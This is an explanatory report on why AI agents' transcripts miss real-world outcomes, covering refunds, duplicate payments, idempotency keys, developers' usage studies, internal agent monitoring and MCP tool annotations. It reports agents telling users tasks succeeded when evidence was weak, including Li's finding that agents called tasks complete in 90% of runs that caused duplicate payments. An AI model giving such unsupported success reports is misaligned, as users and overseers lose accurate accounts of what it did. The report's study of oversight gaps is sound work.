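# Observing the Real-World Outcomes of AI Agents' Actions Beyond the Transcript

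## What does an agent's transcript record, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or calling outside services. The developer is the company that trains the model and serves it over the internet, such as Anthropic with its Claude models or OpenAI with its GPT models. The operator is the business or person that builds or runs an agent on a developer's model, such as an online shop with an automated help desk. Someone who later wants to know what an agent did usually opens the transcript, which contains the prompts, the model's outputs, its tool calls and the values the tools returned.

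An agent's actions can change systems outside its own process, such as a bank's ledger, a customer database, or a stranger's inbox. Each such change is an external effect. An external effect that wasn't requested as part of the task is a side effect, though programmers often use "side effect" for any change, intended or not. The outcome of an action consists of its external effects and whatever follows from them, including how other people react. A complete and accurate transcript can therefore leave the outcome unknown. How much it leaves out depends a good deal on the systems that connect the model to the world.

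### How an agent acts

The model only produces output for other software to act on. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The operator gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema, which is a template for the tool's inputs. To use a tool, the model emits a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The operator's program usually runs the tool and sends back the result, though Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The model then continues from the result, and the cycle repeats until it stops calling tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle, and the tools it suggests giving a model include one that issues refunds for lost orders.

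In an invented example of that kind, a customer tells a shop's help desk that her parcel never came. The help desk's agent decides that she should get a refund.

1. The model emits a call to a refund tool, with her order number and the amount, 120 euros.
2. The shop's program reads the call and sends a refund request to the shop's payment company.
3. The payment company creates a refund in its own records, or rejects the request.
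4. The shop's program returns one word to the model: "accepted".
5. The model tells the customer that her refund is done.

All of this takes a few seconds. No bank has moved any money yet.

The transcript of this run holds the shop's instructions to the agent, the customer's complaint, the call with its order number and amount, the word "accepted" and the closing message. That is enough to settle quite a few questions. A reviewer can see whether the agent asked the customer to identify herself, whether it requested the right amount, and whether its closing message went further than the tool's reply. But the transcript lacks:

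- whether the refund settled, meaning that 120 euros arrived in an account of hers
- whether the payment that the shop refunded was her payment or another customer's
- whether she got the money twice, for instance because a human colleague had already refunded her that morning
- what she did afterwards (she may have bought a replacement elsewhere, complained to her bank, or kept the original parcel when it turned up two days late).

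The model can't see any more than the reviewer can. According to Anthropic, Claude never receives the operator's code, only the schema and the returned result. When it writes "Your refund is done," it is inferring that from the single word "accepted," which is weak evidence. HTTP, the protocol that web services use to exchange requests, has a status code with the same name. According to the reference page *202 Accepted*, the code means that a server has received a request but has not finished processing it, and may not have started. The server might never act on the request, and HTTP has no way to send the result later.

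### Where the chain can break

The model's request and the customer's bank account are several steps apart, and the links between them fail for different reasons.

An agent's request may not be carried out, because the operator's program can do something different or nothing at all. For example, the sample code in OpenAI's guide includes a function for sending email. According to a comment in the code, the function prints its inputs and sends no message. Yet it returns the status "sent", and in a sample reply further down the page the model tells the user "I've sent that email to Bob". The function is a placeholder that programmers are told to replace with their own services, but a working mail tool that returned the same status would leave the same transcript. The problem also arises in live traffic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that the company cannot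 tell whether the financial trades Claude orders ever take place.

Good engineering can make the transcript leave out more. OpenAI advises operators not to make the model fill in anything that their program already has. If the user's order number is available from an earlier menu, the refund tool should take no inputs, and the program should add the number itself. This probably prevents errors, since the model can't mistype the number, but it also keeps the number out of the tool call. If the program attaches the wrong order, the call still looks normal. The same guide recommends merging functions that always run one after the other, and its example moves the code that marks a location into the function that queries it. A reader of the transcript would then see a query, with no sign that it also changed something.

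Suppose instead that the shop's program works, and that its payment processor is Stripe. The link from execution to changed state is now the weak one. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a refund begins as a request to the customer's bank or card issuer, and the customer sees the money about 5 to 10 business days later. If the shop's Stripe balance is too low, a card refund waits until the balance recovers, while refunds to most other payment methods fail. A closed bank account can also make a refund fail, and the money may then take up to 30 days to return to the shop. Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses* defines "Refunded" to mean that Stripe has initiated the refund, which "doesn't guarantee that the refund has landed on the customer's side".

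Stripe describes failed refunds as rare, so when the agent says a refund is done, it will usually turn out to be right. But the transcript looks the same when the refund fails.

The transcript also lacks details needed to tell whether the refund went to the right account and whether the customer was paid twice. Stripe sends refunds only to the payment method that the customer originally used, so the money cannot go to an arbitrary account. But if the agent refunds the wrong payment, the 120 euros go to another customer's card. Stripe also refuses refunds that add up to more than the original payment, so two refunds of 120 euros cannot both succeed on a 120-euro order, though they can on a 300-euro order. Stripe warns that a customer who paid by bank debit can also be credited twice if the shop issues a refund while her bank opens a dispute over the same transaction. In that case the agent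 made no mistake, and its run would look normal.

Later updates about the refund go to the shop, not the agent. Stripe automatically notifies the shop's server when a refund changes or fails, but the shop has to build its own way of passing that notice on to staff or customers. By then the agent's run has been over for days. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) distinguishes what happened in the world from what the software has observed of it. That distinction applies here because whether the refund arrived does not depend on the transcript's last entry.

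The end state is what an observer would find by looking at the affected system after the agent has stopped. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, uses the word "outcome" in this narrower sense. In its example, an agent says "Your flight has been booked", and the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also sketches a test for a refund agent that checks the transcript and the end state separately. One check looks through the tool calls for identity verification and a refund of no more than 100 (the sketch gives no currency). Another looks at the records themselves to confirm that the refund is marked "processed" and the support ticket "resolved".

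A tester can do this because they own the database and decide when the trial ends. A real refund has no such stopping point. It could be pending a minute after the agent stops, and a week later it could have reached the customer's statement or failed without anyone having heard about it yet. Because the state can keep changing, any claim about the end state of a live system needs to include the date it describes.

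For some kinds of work this break hardly matters. A coding agent that edits a file and then runs the tests gets the test output back as a tool result, so its transcript contains direct evidence of the code's state at that moment. The transcript contains less evidence when the affected system is slower or belongs to someone else, and both are true of payments.

Even a perfect view of the end state would not show what that state later leads to. Suppose the money arrives, and the shop then finds that the parcel had been delivered to a neighbour. The shop can ask for its 120 euros back, but it cannot undo the customer's purchase of a replacement in the meantime or the angry review she posted. Trofimov and Novikov give the case of a supplier who acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws. Withdrawing the offer does not undo what the supplier did. A query to Stripe would not show consequences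 like these, because they are things other people decided to do.

Side effects can reach people who took no part in the conversation. Some marketplaces set up Stripe so that a refund comes out of the individual seller's account. If the shop in the example is one of these marketplaces, the agent took the 120 euros from a seller it had no contact with.

### Who can see what

Most of the evidence exists, but different parties hold different pieces of it. The table uses the refund as its example, with the marketplace seller as the outsider. An outsider is someone affected by the action who is not the developer, the operator or the agent's user.

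| Party | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (serves the model) | Prompts, tool calls and returned values that pass through its service; also the execution of the few tools it runs itself | The operator's code, whether the refund request went out, any human check at the shop, the bank's response |
| Operator (the shop) | The transcript, its own code and order records, its payment balance, Stripe's notices about the refund | The customer's bank account; what she does next, unless she gets in touch |
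| Tool provider (the payment company) | The refund request, its status, disputes, money that a bank sends back | The conversation, the reason for the refund, what the agent told the customer |
| Outsider (the seller) | A debit of 120 euros | The transcript; possibly that an agent made the decision at all |

The operator is clearly in the best position of the four, but it still has to trust that the last step happened. The tool provider is in almost the opposite position. Stripe, for example, can follow the money closely but has no way to tell whether the customer deserved the refund, because a refund request needs little more than a payment identifier, plus an amount if the refund is partial.

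The customer is the agent's user, so she has no row. She sees the chat window and her bank statement but none of the steps between them. She is well placed to notice a refund that never came, but she can also be mistaken. Stripe notes that when a shop refunds a payment very soon after taking it, the original charge may disappear from the statement, with no separate credit. A customer looking for an incoming 120 euros will not find it and may complain about a refund that worked.

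### Missing evidence and unread evidence

A bad refund sometimes stays hidden for weeks because the transcript contains no evidence of the problem. For example, if the tool returned "accepted" and the customer's bank sent the money back nine days later, even a careful reviewer could not have learned that from the transcript.

In other versions of the example, the transcript does contain the error. The tool might return "pending, insufficient funds" and the agent might tell the customer that her refund is done anyway, or the agent might type 1,200 euros where it should have typed 120. The refund then goes wrong because nobody read the transcript. With enough runs a day, transcripts normally go unread, and a developer may have privacy reasons for not opening its customers' transcripts at all.

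People easily confuse the two failures because both look like "the logs didn't catch it", and the confusion matters because the remedies are very different. More reviewers, or a second model that reads every transcript, would catch the 1,200 euros but not the returned payment, which requires data from the payment company or the bank. Collecting bank data without looking at it only replaces missing evidence with unread evidence, which doesn't help the customer.

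In an intermediate case, which may well be common, the shop records the outcome outside the transcript. Stripe's notice of the failed refund reaches the shop's server and goes into a payments log, while the transcript sits in another log, under another team, and nothing links the two. How the shop can match them later depends on what the refund tool returns, and OpenAI leaves the format of that value up to the operator. If the tool returns the identifier that Stripe gives to each refund, a program can match the notice to the run that caused it. If the tool returns only "accepted", someone has to work out the match from times and amounts.

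## How much can a model developer see of its customers' agents?

When a developer serves its own model, every request from an operator's agent passes through the developer's computers. The developer can therefore see activity across thousands of businesses, which no single operator can. But it sees separate requests, and usually can't tell which ones belong to the same job or what happened after the last one. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, is probably the most detailed public study of such traffic. In it, Anthropic conceded that it could not confirm Claude's financial trades.

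### What Anthropic measured

The data came from two sources. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which operators' programs send requests to Claude. This sample covers many kinds of business but shows only one call at a time. The other was a set of complete sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. These all come from a single product, which people overwhelmingly use for programming.

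For privacy reasons the researchers could not inspect the customers' data, so they had Claude rate each call based on the call itself, the operator's instructions and the conversation up to that point. Claude scored the call's risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm), and used a similar scale for how independently the agent seemed to be working. It also judged whether the agent had safeguards, whether a human took part, and whether the action was reversible.

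By these ratings, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic warns that its estimates of human involvement are too high and treats them as upper bounds. It extends the warning to the 80% figure. When its researchers checked Claude's ratings by hand, the ratings of no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. For instance, the transcript of an agent that moderates users' messages contains plenty of human writing, although nobody is steering the agent.

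The 73% could also be too low, because a human check at the shop leaves no trace in the API traffic, as Anthropic acknowledges. "Upper bound" is therefore a little too strong, since it holds for people who appear in the conversation but not for people who review the work afterwards. The 73% is better read as a rough figure for visible human involvement.

Apparent human involvement was less common on more complex tasks. It was present in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% of calls on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler or hunting for unknown security flaws.

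Among the groups of calls with the highest average risk, Anthropic lists planting hidden code that leaks access keys (6.0 out of 10), moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory (4.8) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4). The company thinks many of the riskiest groups are evaluations, in which someone is testing how an agent behaves, so some of them may have had no external effect. Claude's ratings do not distinguish tests from production, since a call to a mock bank can look exactly like a call to a real one. Anthropic also dropped any group with too few calls or customers, to protect privacy, so a dangerous use by one or two customers would not appear in the results.

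### What the 0.8% counts

In a sample of 998,481 calls, 0.8% is about 8,000. If Anthropic drew the calls independently, the margin of sampling error is only about 175 calls either way. Claude's mistakes in rating the calls matter much more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of all the calls were irreversible but Claude marked them as reversible. The true number would then be nearly 18,000. If Claude instead marked 0.8% of reversible calls as irreversible, it would flag about 8,000 calls even if the sample contained no irreversible actions.

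Even a perfect rater would only be sorting requests by type, which reveals little about their outcomes. An email to a customer is irreversible, but most such emails are presumably fine, and some will have bounced or gone to a test address. Conversely, an action rated "reversible" can become permanent. When an agent changes the delivery address on an order, anyone at the shop can change it back, but only until the parcel ships. A rater can't tell from the call whether somebody will notice in time.

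In a March 2026 submission to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic (2026) wrote that whether an agent's action is consequential often depends on facts about the deployment that the model cannot see. Claude has the same limitation when it rates other agents' calls, because it works from much the same text. In one of the submission's examples, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes those that meet either. A rater would see a permitted tool and an instruction that seems to cover its use.

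The 0.8% is an estimate of how often agents request actions that look hard to undo. A steady rise over the next few years would be worth knowing about. It isn't an error rate or a harm rate, and turning it into either would require data from the systems where the actions took effect.

The 0.8% figure is also a rate per call, not per job. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of logs from coding agents that run in the cloud on GitHub, contains 28.5 million tool calls, an average of 45.6 for each session with a non-empty log. If each of 45.6 calls had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about three sessions in ten would contain at least one irreversible call. Coding sessions may have a lower rate than the API average, so this is only an illustration of scale. The irreversible calls could just as well be concentrated in a few sessions. A single agent that sends thousands of customer emails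 would add many irreversible calls but only one deployment. To find out how the calls are distributed, Anthropic would have to know which ones belong to the same run.

### Why requests don't add up to runs

Anthropic says it has no reliable way to follow a customer's agent from one request to the next. Requests to the API arrive independently, and the company sees only part of how its customers have built their agents. Each request includes a conversation history, so the rater could see some of what came before each call, but not what came after it or what happened in other conversations. The problem is getting worse because operators increasingly split one job among several agents that work at the same time.

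In the refund example, suppose one agent orders the refund and another writes the confirmation email. Ten days later the customer writes that the money hasn't arrived, and the help desk opens a new conversation. To the developer, these may look like three unrelated requests. The complaint is evidence about the refund's outcome and is already in the developer's traffic, but the developer has no reliable way to link it to the call that ordered the refund. Better linking would recover some outcomes, though only those that somebody later mentions to an agent on the same model. It would also give the developer a much fuller picture of its customers' businesses, which is presumably why Anthropic asks for methods that preserve privacy.

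The missing links also distort the sample. Because Anthropic sampled calls, an agent that edits files 200 times in a run has 200 times the weight of an agent that makes one payment and stops. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, but its share of the jobs could be quite different.

Claude Code mostly avoids the linking problem, and its results are much more detailed. The median turn, from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026. New users let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift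 from approving each step to watching and intervening.

All of that describes how people supervise the agent. The closest thing to an outcome measure comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude classified the sessions to judge whether the tasks had succeeded. Programming sessions often include test results, which make that judgment more reliable. They don't show what happens after the session ends. In 7% of the interruptions that Anthropic analysed, users stopped Claude to do the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code, so the record ends at about the point where the code starts to affect other people.

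### What other developers have published

OpenAI has studied Codex, its agent for coding and other office work, in a similar way. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to analyse usage without reading users' messages. They found that weekly active users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced human over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

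These figures measure activity. The eight hours are an estimate of how long a person would need to do the work requested, and the agent may have done it wrong. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text and code per month in June 2026 as in November 2025, measured in tokens (the small units of text that models process), but this doesn't show how much of it anyone used. An agent that did everything wrong could score highly on all five measures that Johnston and colleagues use to describe heavy use: output volume, task complexity, reusable instructions, running time and the number of agents working in parallel.

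The team checked one of its classifiers, which sorts users into developers, general office workers and personal users, by comparing its labels for a small sample of OpenAI employees with job titles in the company's HR records. The classifier labeled more than 90% of the engineers as developers. There is no comparable record for checking whether a memo that Codex drafted was any good.

Johnston and colleagues also describe two studies of agents made by Perplexity, an AI search company. One covers what people use a browser agent for. The other compares a search product with a more autonomous one on matched tasks, and finds that the autonomous product does more of the work and cuts completion time. Completion time is a result of the work, but it doesn't measure whether the work was done correctly, since an agent can quickly make a booking for the wrong day.

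OpenAI runs an automated monitor over the coding agents that its own employees use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest severity level. OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is a useful check because those reports did not depend on the monitor. This suggests that a developer can largely solve the problem of unread transcripts for agents used internally. Monitoring helps less with missing evidence, because an effect that left no trace in the transcript and that no employee noticed would appear in neither the alerts nor the employees' reports.

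None of the headline figures in these publications counts outcomes. Anthropic told the standards centre that no single company's user base is representative, and asked for more companies to publish what they find. More studies of the same kind would help compare usage, but they would not count outcomes either.

### How the view changes with the deployment

How much a developer can learn depends heavily on who runs the agent and on what terms. Some business customers have a contract term called zero data retention, under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs after answering a request, though the exact terms and exceptions vary. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own computers.

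| Deployment | What reaches the developer | What it can study later |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own product, such as Claude Code or Codex | Whole sessions, including approvals and interruptions | A job from start to finish, up to the end of the session |
| Ordinary API traffic | Separate requests, with whatever history the operator's program sends | Single calls and their context |
| API traffic under zero data retention | The same requests, but only while the developer answers them | At most, counts or flags that it made at the time |
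| Open-weight model that others run | Nothing, unless someone reports back | Nothing |

In the higher rows of the table, the developer can see more of the transcript, but still not the bank's response. If a hosting company serves an open-weight model to others, that company, instead of the developer, can see roughly what the second row describes. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, no outside company can see even that much.

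A product company can also stand between the model developer and the user. GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the workflow runs in *AgentLogs*, but 56.4% of the sessions ran on a Claude model, which another company develops. Researchers could study these sessions whole because the logs were available on GitHub, though the logs for a quarter of them do not record which model ran.

Researchers can also study agents without developers' logs by counting downloads of the tools agents use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Tools that change something, such as those that edit files or send emails, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This method covers agents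 on any model, including open-weight ones. It can also give early warning, as when an unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared in the data months before Anthropic and OpenAI built their own. But Stein could not observe whether anyone's agent ever called the downloaded tools. Software development tools make up 90% of these downloads, compared with nearly 50% of the calls in Anthropic's API sample. Downloads and calls are different measures, so the figures need not agree, but a reader who saw only one of the studies would get a rather different idea of what agents do.

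Agent companies tell the public even less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Twelve give users no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they hit a usage limit, while ten provide detailed traces of the agent's actions. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers disclose a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. The researchers used only public documents and correspondence, and just four companies sent substantive comments, so some of the missing entries may reflect practices that companies haven't made public.

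One case study by Staufer and colleagues is Breeze, an agent builder from the business software company HubSpot. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, and the customer decides what the agent does and when it starts. Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither HubSpot nor its customer can fully see what the other has contributed. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect how the model behaves. OpenAI is one step further from the customer's database than HubSpot.

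The systems that receive agents' actions often can't identify them as coming from an agent. Only 7 of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers that websites can use to recognise them, and 6 present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify their origin. A site that receives an order from one of the others may have a complete record of the order without being able to tell that an agent placed it.

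## Why can a tool call that reports success hide a wrong outcome?

A tool can truthfully report success and the job can still end badly, because the reply covers only one call at one moment. The outcome depends on all the job's calls together, including any whose replies never arrived. Trofimov and Novikov modeled this problem and used the model to describe eight kinds of failure.

### Events and observations

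In their model, the history of a job consists of events and observations. Events include each attempt by the agent's software, each external effect that followed, and anything outsiders did in response. Observations are the software's information about each attempt, which is "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". A payment either went through or didn't, so "unknown" describes only the software's information.

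The model also separates an operation from the attempts to carry it out. Paying a particular invoice is one operation, and retrying it after a timeout is a second attempt. A job ends when the software either commits or aborts. Committing means treating the job as finished and relying on certain operations having taken effect. An effect survives unless a later action, called a compensation, cancels it, as a refund cancels a payment. Trofimov and Novikov call a job safe if its surviving effects fit the way it ended, and their eight anomalies are patterns that a safe system should rule out.

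| Anomaly | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One operation takes effect twice | The agent pays an invoice, gets no reply and pays it again |
| Missing effect | The job finishes although something it relied on never happened | The agent assumes that an unconfirmed payment went through and closes the order |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent cancels an action without knowing whether it happened | The agent orders a refund for a payment that may never have gone through |
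| Residue | An abandoned job leaves an effect behind | The agent calls off a trip but cannot return the flight ticket |
| Premature effect | An action takes effect before the decision it depends on | A job offer goes out, and the manager then refuses to approve it |
| Contaminated work | Finished work depends on something that the agent later cancels | Invitations name a meeting room that another part of the job then releases |
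| Conflicting effects | Two jobs change the same thing with no agreed order | Two coding agents publish incompatible updates to the same file |
| Phantom compensation | The agent cancels an action, but someone's reaction to it remains | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws |

Duplicated effects, missing effects and orphaned compensations occur when the software can't confirm an outcome and then retries, carries on or cancels, respectively. Residue, premature effects and contaminated work come from how a single job arranges its steps, and can occur even if every reply is prompt and accurate. Conflicting effects and phantom compensation require another party.

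The catalogue excludes ordinary mistakes, such as booking a hotel in the wrong city, and tools with false descriptions. An agent could therefore avoid all eight anomalies and still do the wrong thing.

### The invoice and the trip

The duplicated invoice happens in five steps.

1. The agent sends a request to pay the invoice.
2. The payment goes through.
3. The acknowledgment gets lost on the way back, so the software records the outcome as unknown.
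4. The agent sends the request again.
5. The second payment goes through, and this time the reply arrives.

The transcript shows a timeout followed by a success. It would show the same thing if the first request had never arrived and the supplier had been paid only once. The success message is true, but it refers only to the second payment.

In the other example, an agent has 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed exactly as requested, but together they cost 1,600 euros, so the software aborts the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the user has spent 900 euros on a trip that isn't happening.

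A reviewer could find the problem with the trip by adding two numbers in the transcript, although the agent learned the total only after it had made both bookings. The invoice transcript has no numbers that a reviewer could add to find the problem.

### When two histories leave the same transcript

The invoice example illustrates a general argument. Let *w* be a complete history of the world, including what happened at the bank. Let *T(w)* be the transcript it produces, and *O(w)* the outcome that someone wants to know, such as how many times the supplier received the money. A reader who has only the transcript must answer with some function of it, *f(T(w))*.

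Now take two histories, *w₁* with one payment and *w₂* with two, that produce the same transcript:

*T(w₁) = T(w₂)*, but *O(w₁) = 1* and *O(w₂) = 2*.

The function *f* returns the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. More generally, let *W(t)* be the set of histories that could have produced a transcript *t*. A reader can be certain of the outcome only if *O* has the same value for every history in *W(t)*. This limit applies to human reviewers and AI models alike, however capable they are.

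Computer scientists have reasoned about networks this way for decades. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) require that what a participant knows be true and depend only on its local history, meaning what it started with and what it has observed since. If two sequences of events give a participant the same local history, it therefore knows the same facts in both, and those facts are true in both. It cannot know that the supplier received two payments if that is true in only one of them.

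Background knowledge and estimates can soften this conclusion. Background knowledge can shrink *W(t)*. If the reader knows that the payment company rejects a second payment for the same invoice, they can rule out the history with two payments. The reader can also estimate which history is more likely. If nine in ten such timeouts turn out to be harmless, "probably paid once" is a sensible answer. But that rate has to come from payment records, because the transcripts would look the same if only one in ten were harmless.

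The argument also applies only to the record the reader has. Halpern and Moses say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact. For example, the operator may know that a request and its retry were for one invoice, while the payment company has a record of two payments. Only someone with both records could identify the duplicate.

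### How many invoices does the agent pay twice?

In an invented example, a company's agent pays 10,000 invoices a month, and 1% of the first attempts, or 100, time out. In 50 of them, the payment has gone through and only the reply is missing. In another 10, the request is slow and will still go through a few minutes later. The other 40 requests never arrived. Assume that a second attempt always works and gets a reply.

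If the agent always tries again at once, the expected number of duplicate payments is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 60.

At an average of 400 euros per invoice, the company overpays its suppliers by 24,000 euros a month. Other responses to a timeout lead to different errors. The operation identifier in the last row of the table is a label that lets the payment company recognise a repeated request.

| Response to a timeout | Expected duplicate payments | Expected missing payments |
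|---|---:|---:|
| Pay again at once | 60 | 0 |
| Assume that the payment went through | 0 | 40 |
| Look for the payment, and pay again if there is none | 10 | 0 |
| Pay again with the same operation identifier | 0 | 0 |

When the agent immediately pays again, all 100 transcripts show a timeout and then a success. A reviewer could flag all 100, and one who knew the 60% figure could correctly predict 60 duplicates, but she still wouldn't know which 60 suppliers to ask for a refund.

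### Operation identifiers, status queries and holds

Programmers usually call an operation identifier an idempotency key. The agent's software attaches one to the operation and reuses it for every attempt. The receiving system stores the identifiers it has handled, and if one comes in again, it returns the original result without repeating the action.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that an agent will produce exactly one effect if it keeps repeating a request with the same identifier until it gets a reply. This holds when the service acts on each identifier at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and can resume an interrupted batch. Repeating the request is then safe whether the first one was lost, slow or successful, so the agent never has to work out which of these happened.

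An agent can also send a status query to ask the receiving system what happened to an operation. Trofimov and Novikov say this can settle an unknown outcome if the answer is authoritative. Simply searching the records, often called a read-back check, is less reliable because a slow request may not have left a record yet. Li shows why by comparing two cases. In the first, the original request has been lost, so an agent that wants to finish must eventually send another. Suppose it does so within 10 minutes. In the second, the original request is slow and takes effect after 11 minutes. The agent sees the same things in both cases for the first 10 minutes, so it sends another request in the second case too, and the action happens twice.

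The agent could avoid this by waiting until the first request can no longer take effect and then checking again. To do that, it must know the maximum delay, which Li says few services document.

Li also tested the problem in a sandbox with six simulated services. Nine recent models went through 25,930 runs with built-in faults such as lost replies, and a program compared each run with a ledger of the actual effects. When only the reply was missing and a check could reveal the effect, the strongest models created duplicates in 0.5% of runs. They had instructions to perform each action exactly once, and they usually checked before trying again. When the request was still on its way, the same models created duplicates in 56% of runs.

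The rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice. In those runs the agent received an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to check. Only an identifier sent with the first request could have prevented the duplicate.

When Li changed the services so that every write action accepted an identifier, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had either left the identifier off the first attempt or changed it for the retry. These rates come from tests with deliberately introduced faults, so they don't show how common duplicates are in everyday use, but they do suggest that tool design can matter more than model quality. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

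The way identifiers are generated can also cause errors. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes one from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window. If a retry falls into the next window, it gets a new identifier, and the service won't recognize it as a duplicate. Two intended payments with the same contents in one window would share an identifier, so the service would ignore the second.

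None of this would have helped with the trip, where the agent already had confirmation that both bookings had succeeded. Trofimov and Novikov suggest quotes and holds for such cases. A quote gives the price without booking anything, so the agent would have seen the 1,600 euros before booking. A hold is a provisional booking that expires unless the agent confirms it. The agent could have held both the flight and the hotel, added up the prices and let both holds lapse. Some experimental runtimes (the software that runs an agent's jobs) can delay or undo actions, but someone first has to specify how each tool behaves.

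### Four limits for the caller

All of these remedies require the tool's owner to build something. Trofimov and Novikov identify four limits on what an agent's software can guarantee if it can only send requests and read replies. They argue for these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work, though Li's proof about slow requests covers part of what they claim.

- **Unknown outcomes.** After an unclear reply, every way of finishing the job carries a risk. Trying again may duplicate the payment, carrying on may leave it missing, and a refund may return money that nobody paid. Aborting without a refund may leave an unwanted payment in place. Waiting avoids all four, but then the job stays unfinished.
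- **Conflicts between irreversible actions.** If two agents have taken irreversible actions whose order matters, software generally cannot repair the conflict afterwards. Something has to put the actions in order beforehand.
- **Reactions by outsiders.** Once someone outside has seen an effect and acted on it, cancelling the effect doesn't cancel the reaction.
- **Several irreversible actions at once.** An agent can't make purchases from two companies take effect as a single step. If its software crashes between them, the user has half a trip. Avoiding this requires both companies to support a procedure in which they first prepare and then confirm together.

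The limit on unknown outcomes is the easiest to remove, since one well-designed tool can remove it for its own operations. Removing the limit on simultaneous purchases seems a lot harder, because competing companies must adopt a common procedure.

### What the Model Context Protocol can express

Whether an agent can use any of these remedies depends on its interface with the tool. For a growing share of tools, that interface is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes it as the de facto standard for connecting AI services. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the protocol's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

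Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines an error flag in the result of a tool call, which the tool's server sets to true if, for example, an outside service fails or an input breaks a rule. If the flag is false, the tool has reported no error, but it hasn't confirmed the outcome. Ordinary results also carry the label "complete", which distinguishes them from replies used to request more input. A refund that the bank will reject next week can therefore still return "complete".

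The standard does not prevent the duplicated invoice. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) states that, under the July revision, a broken response stream loses the request and the client must resend it with a new request number. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat the broken connection as a cancellation, but the server only "should" stop work, as soon as practical. By then the payment may have gone through. Because the retry has a new number, the server can't use that number to recognise it as a repeat. The tool needs a separate identifier among its inputs to do that, and the standard doesn't require one. The NSA warns that implementers often get this protection wrong or overlook it.

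The standard does let a server attach four optional hints, or annotations, to each tool:

- whether the tool only reads data
- whether its changes may be destructive
- whether repeating a call with the same inputs is safe
- whether the tool interacts with an open-ended outside world.

According to a Model Context Protocol blog post (March 2026), a client should assume by default that a tool without annotations can make destructive changes and isn't safe to repeat. The post also warns that a tool an untrusted server labels read-only can still delete the user's files, so clients must not rely on annotations from servers they don't trust.

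To see how providers use these hints, Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the standard's official registry on 27 July 2026 and contacted all 9,234 servers that offered a remote connection. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and together they returned 98,291. The researchers read the tools' descriptions but did not call the tools.

Although 74.0% of the tools have at least one of the hints, a single publisher supplied 45.0% of all the tools and set all four hints on each. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%, and the most common pattern is no hints. The destructive hint appears on 65.8% of the tools, but it doesn't apply to tools that only read data. Only 12.9% of all the tools have a destructive hint that applies, and 3.1% are marked as able to destroy something.

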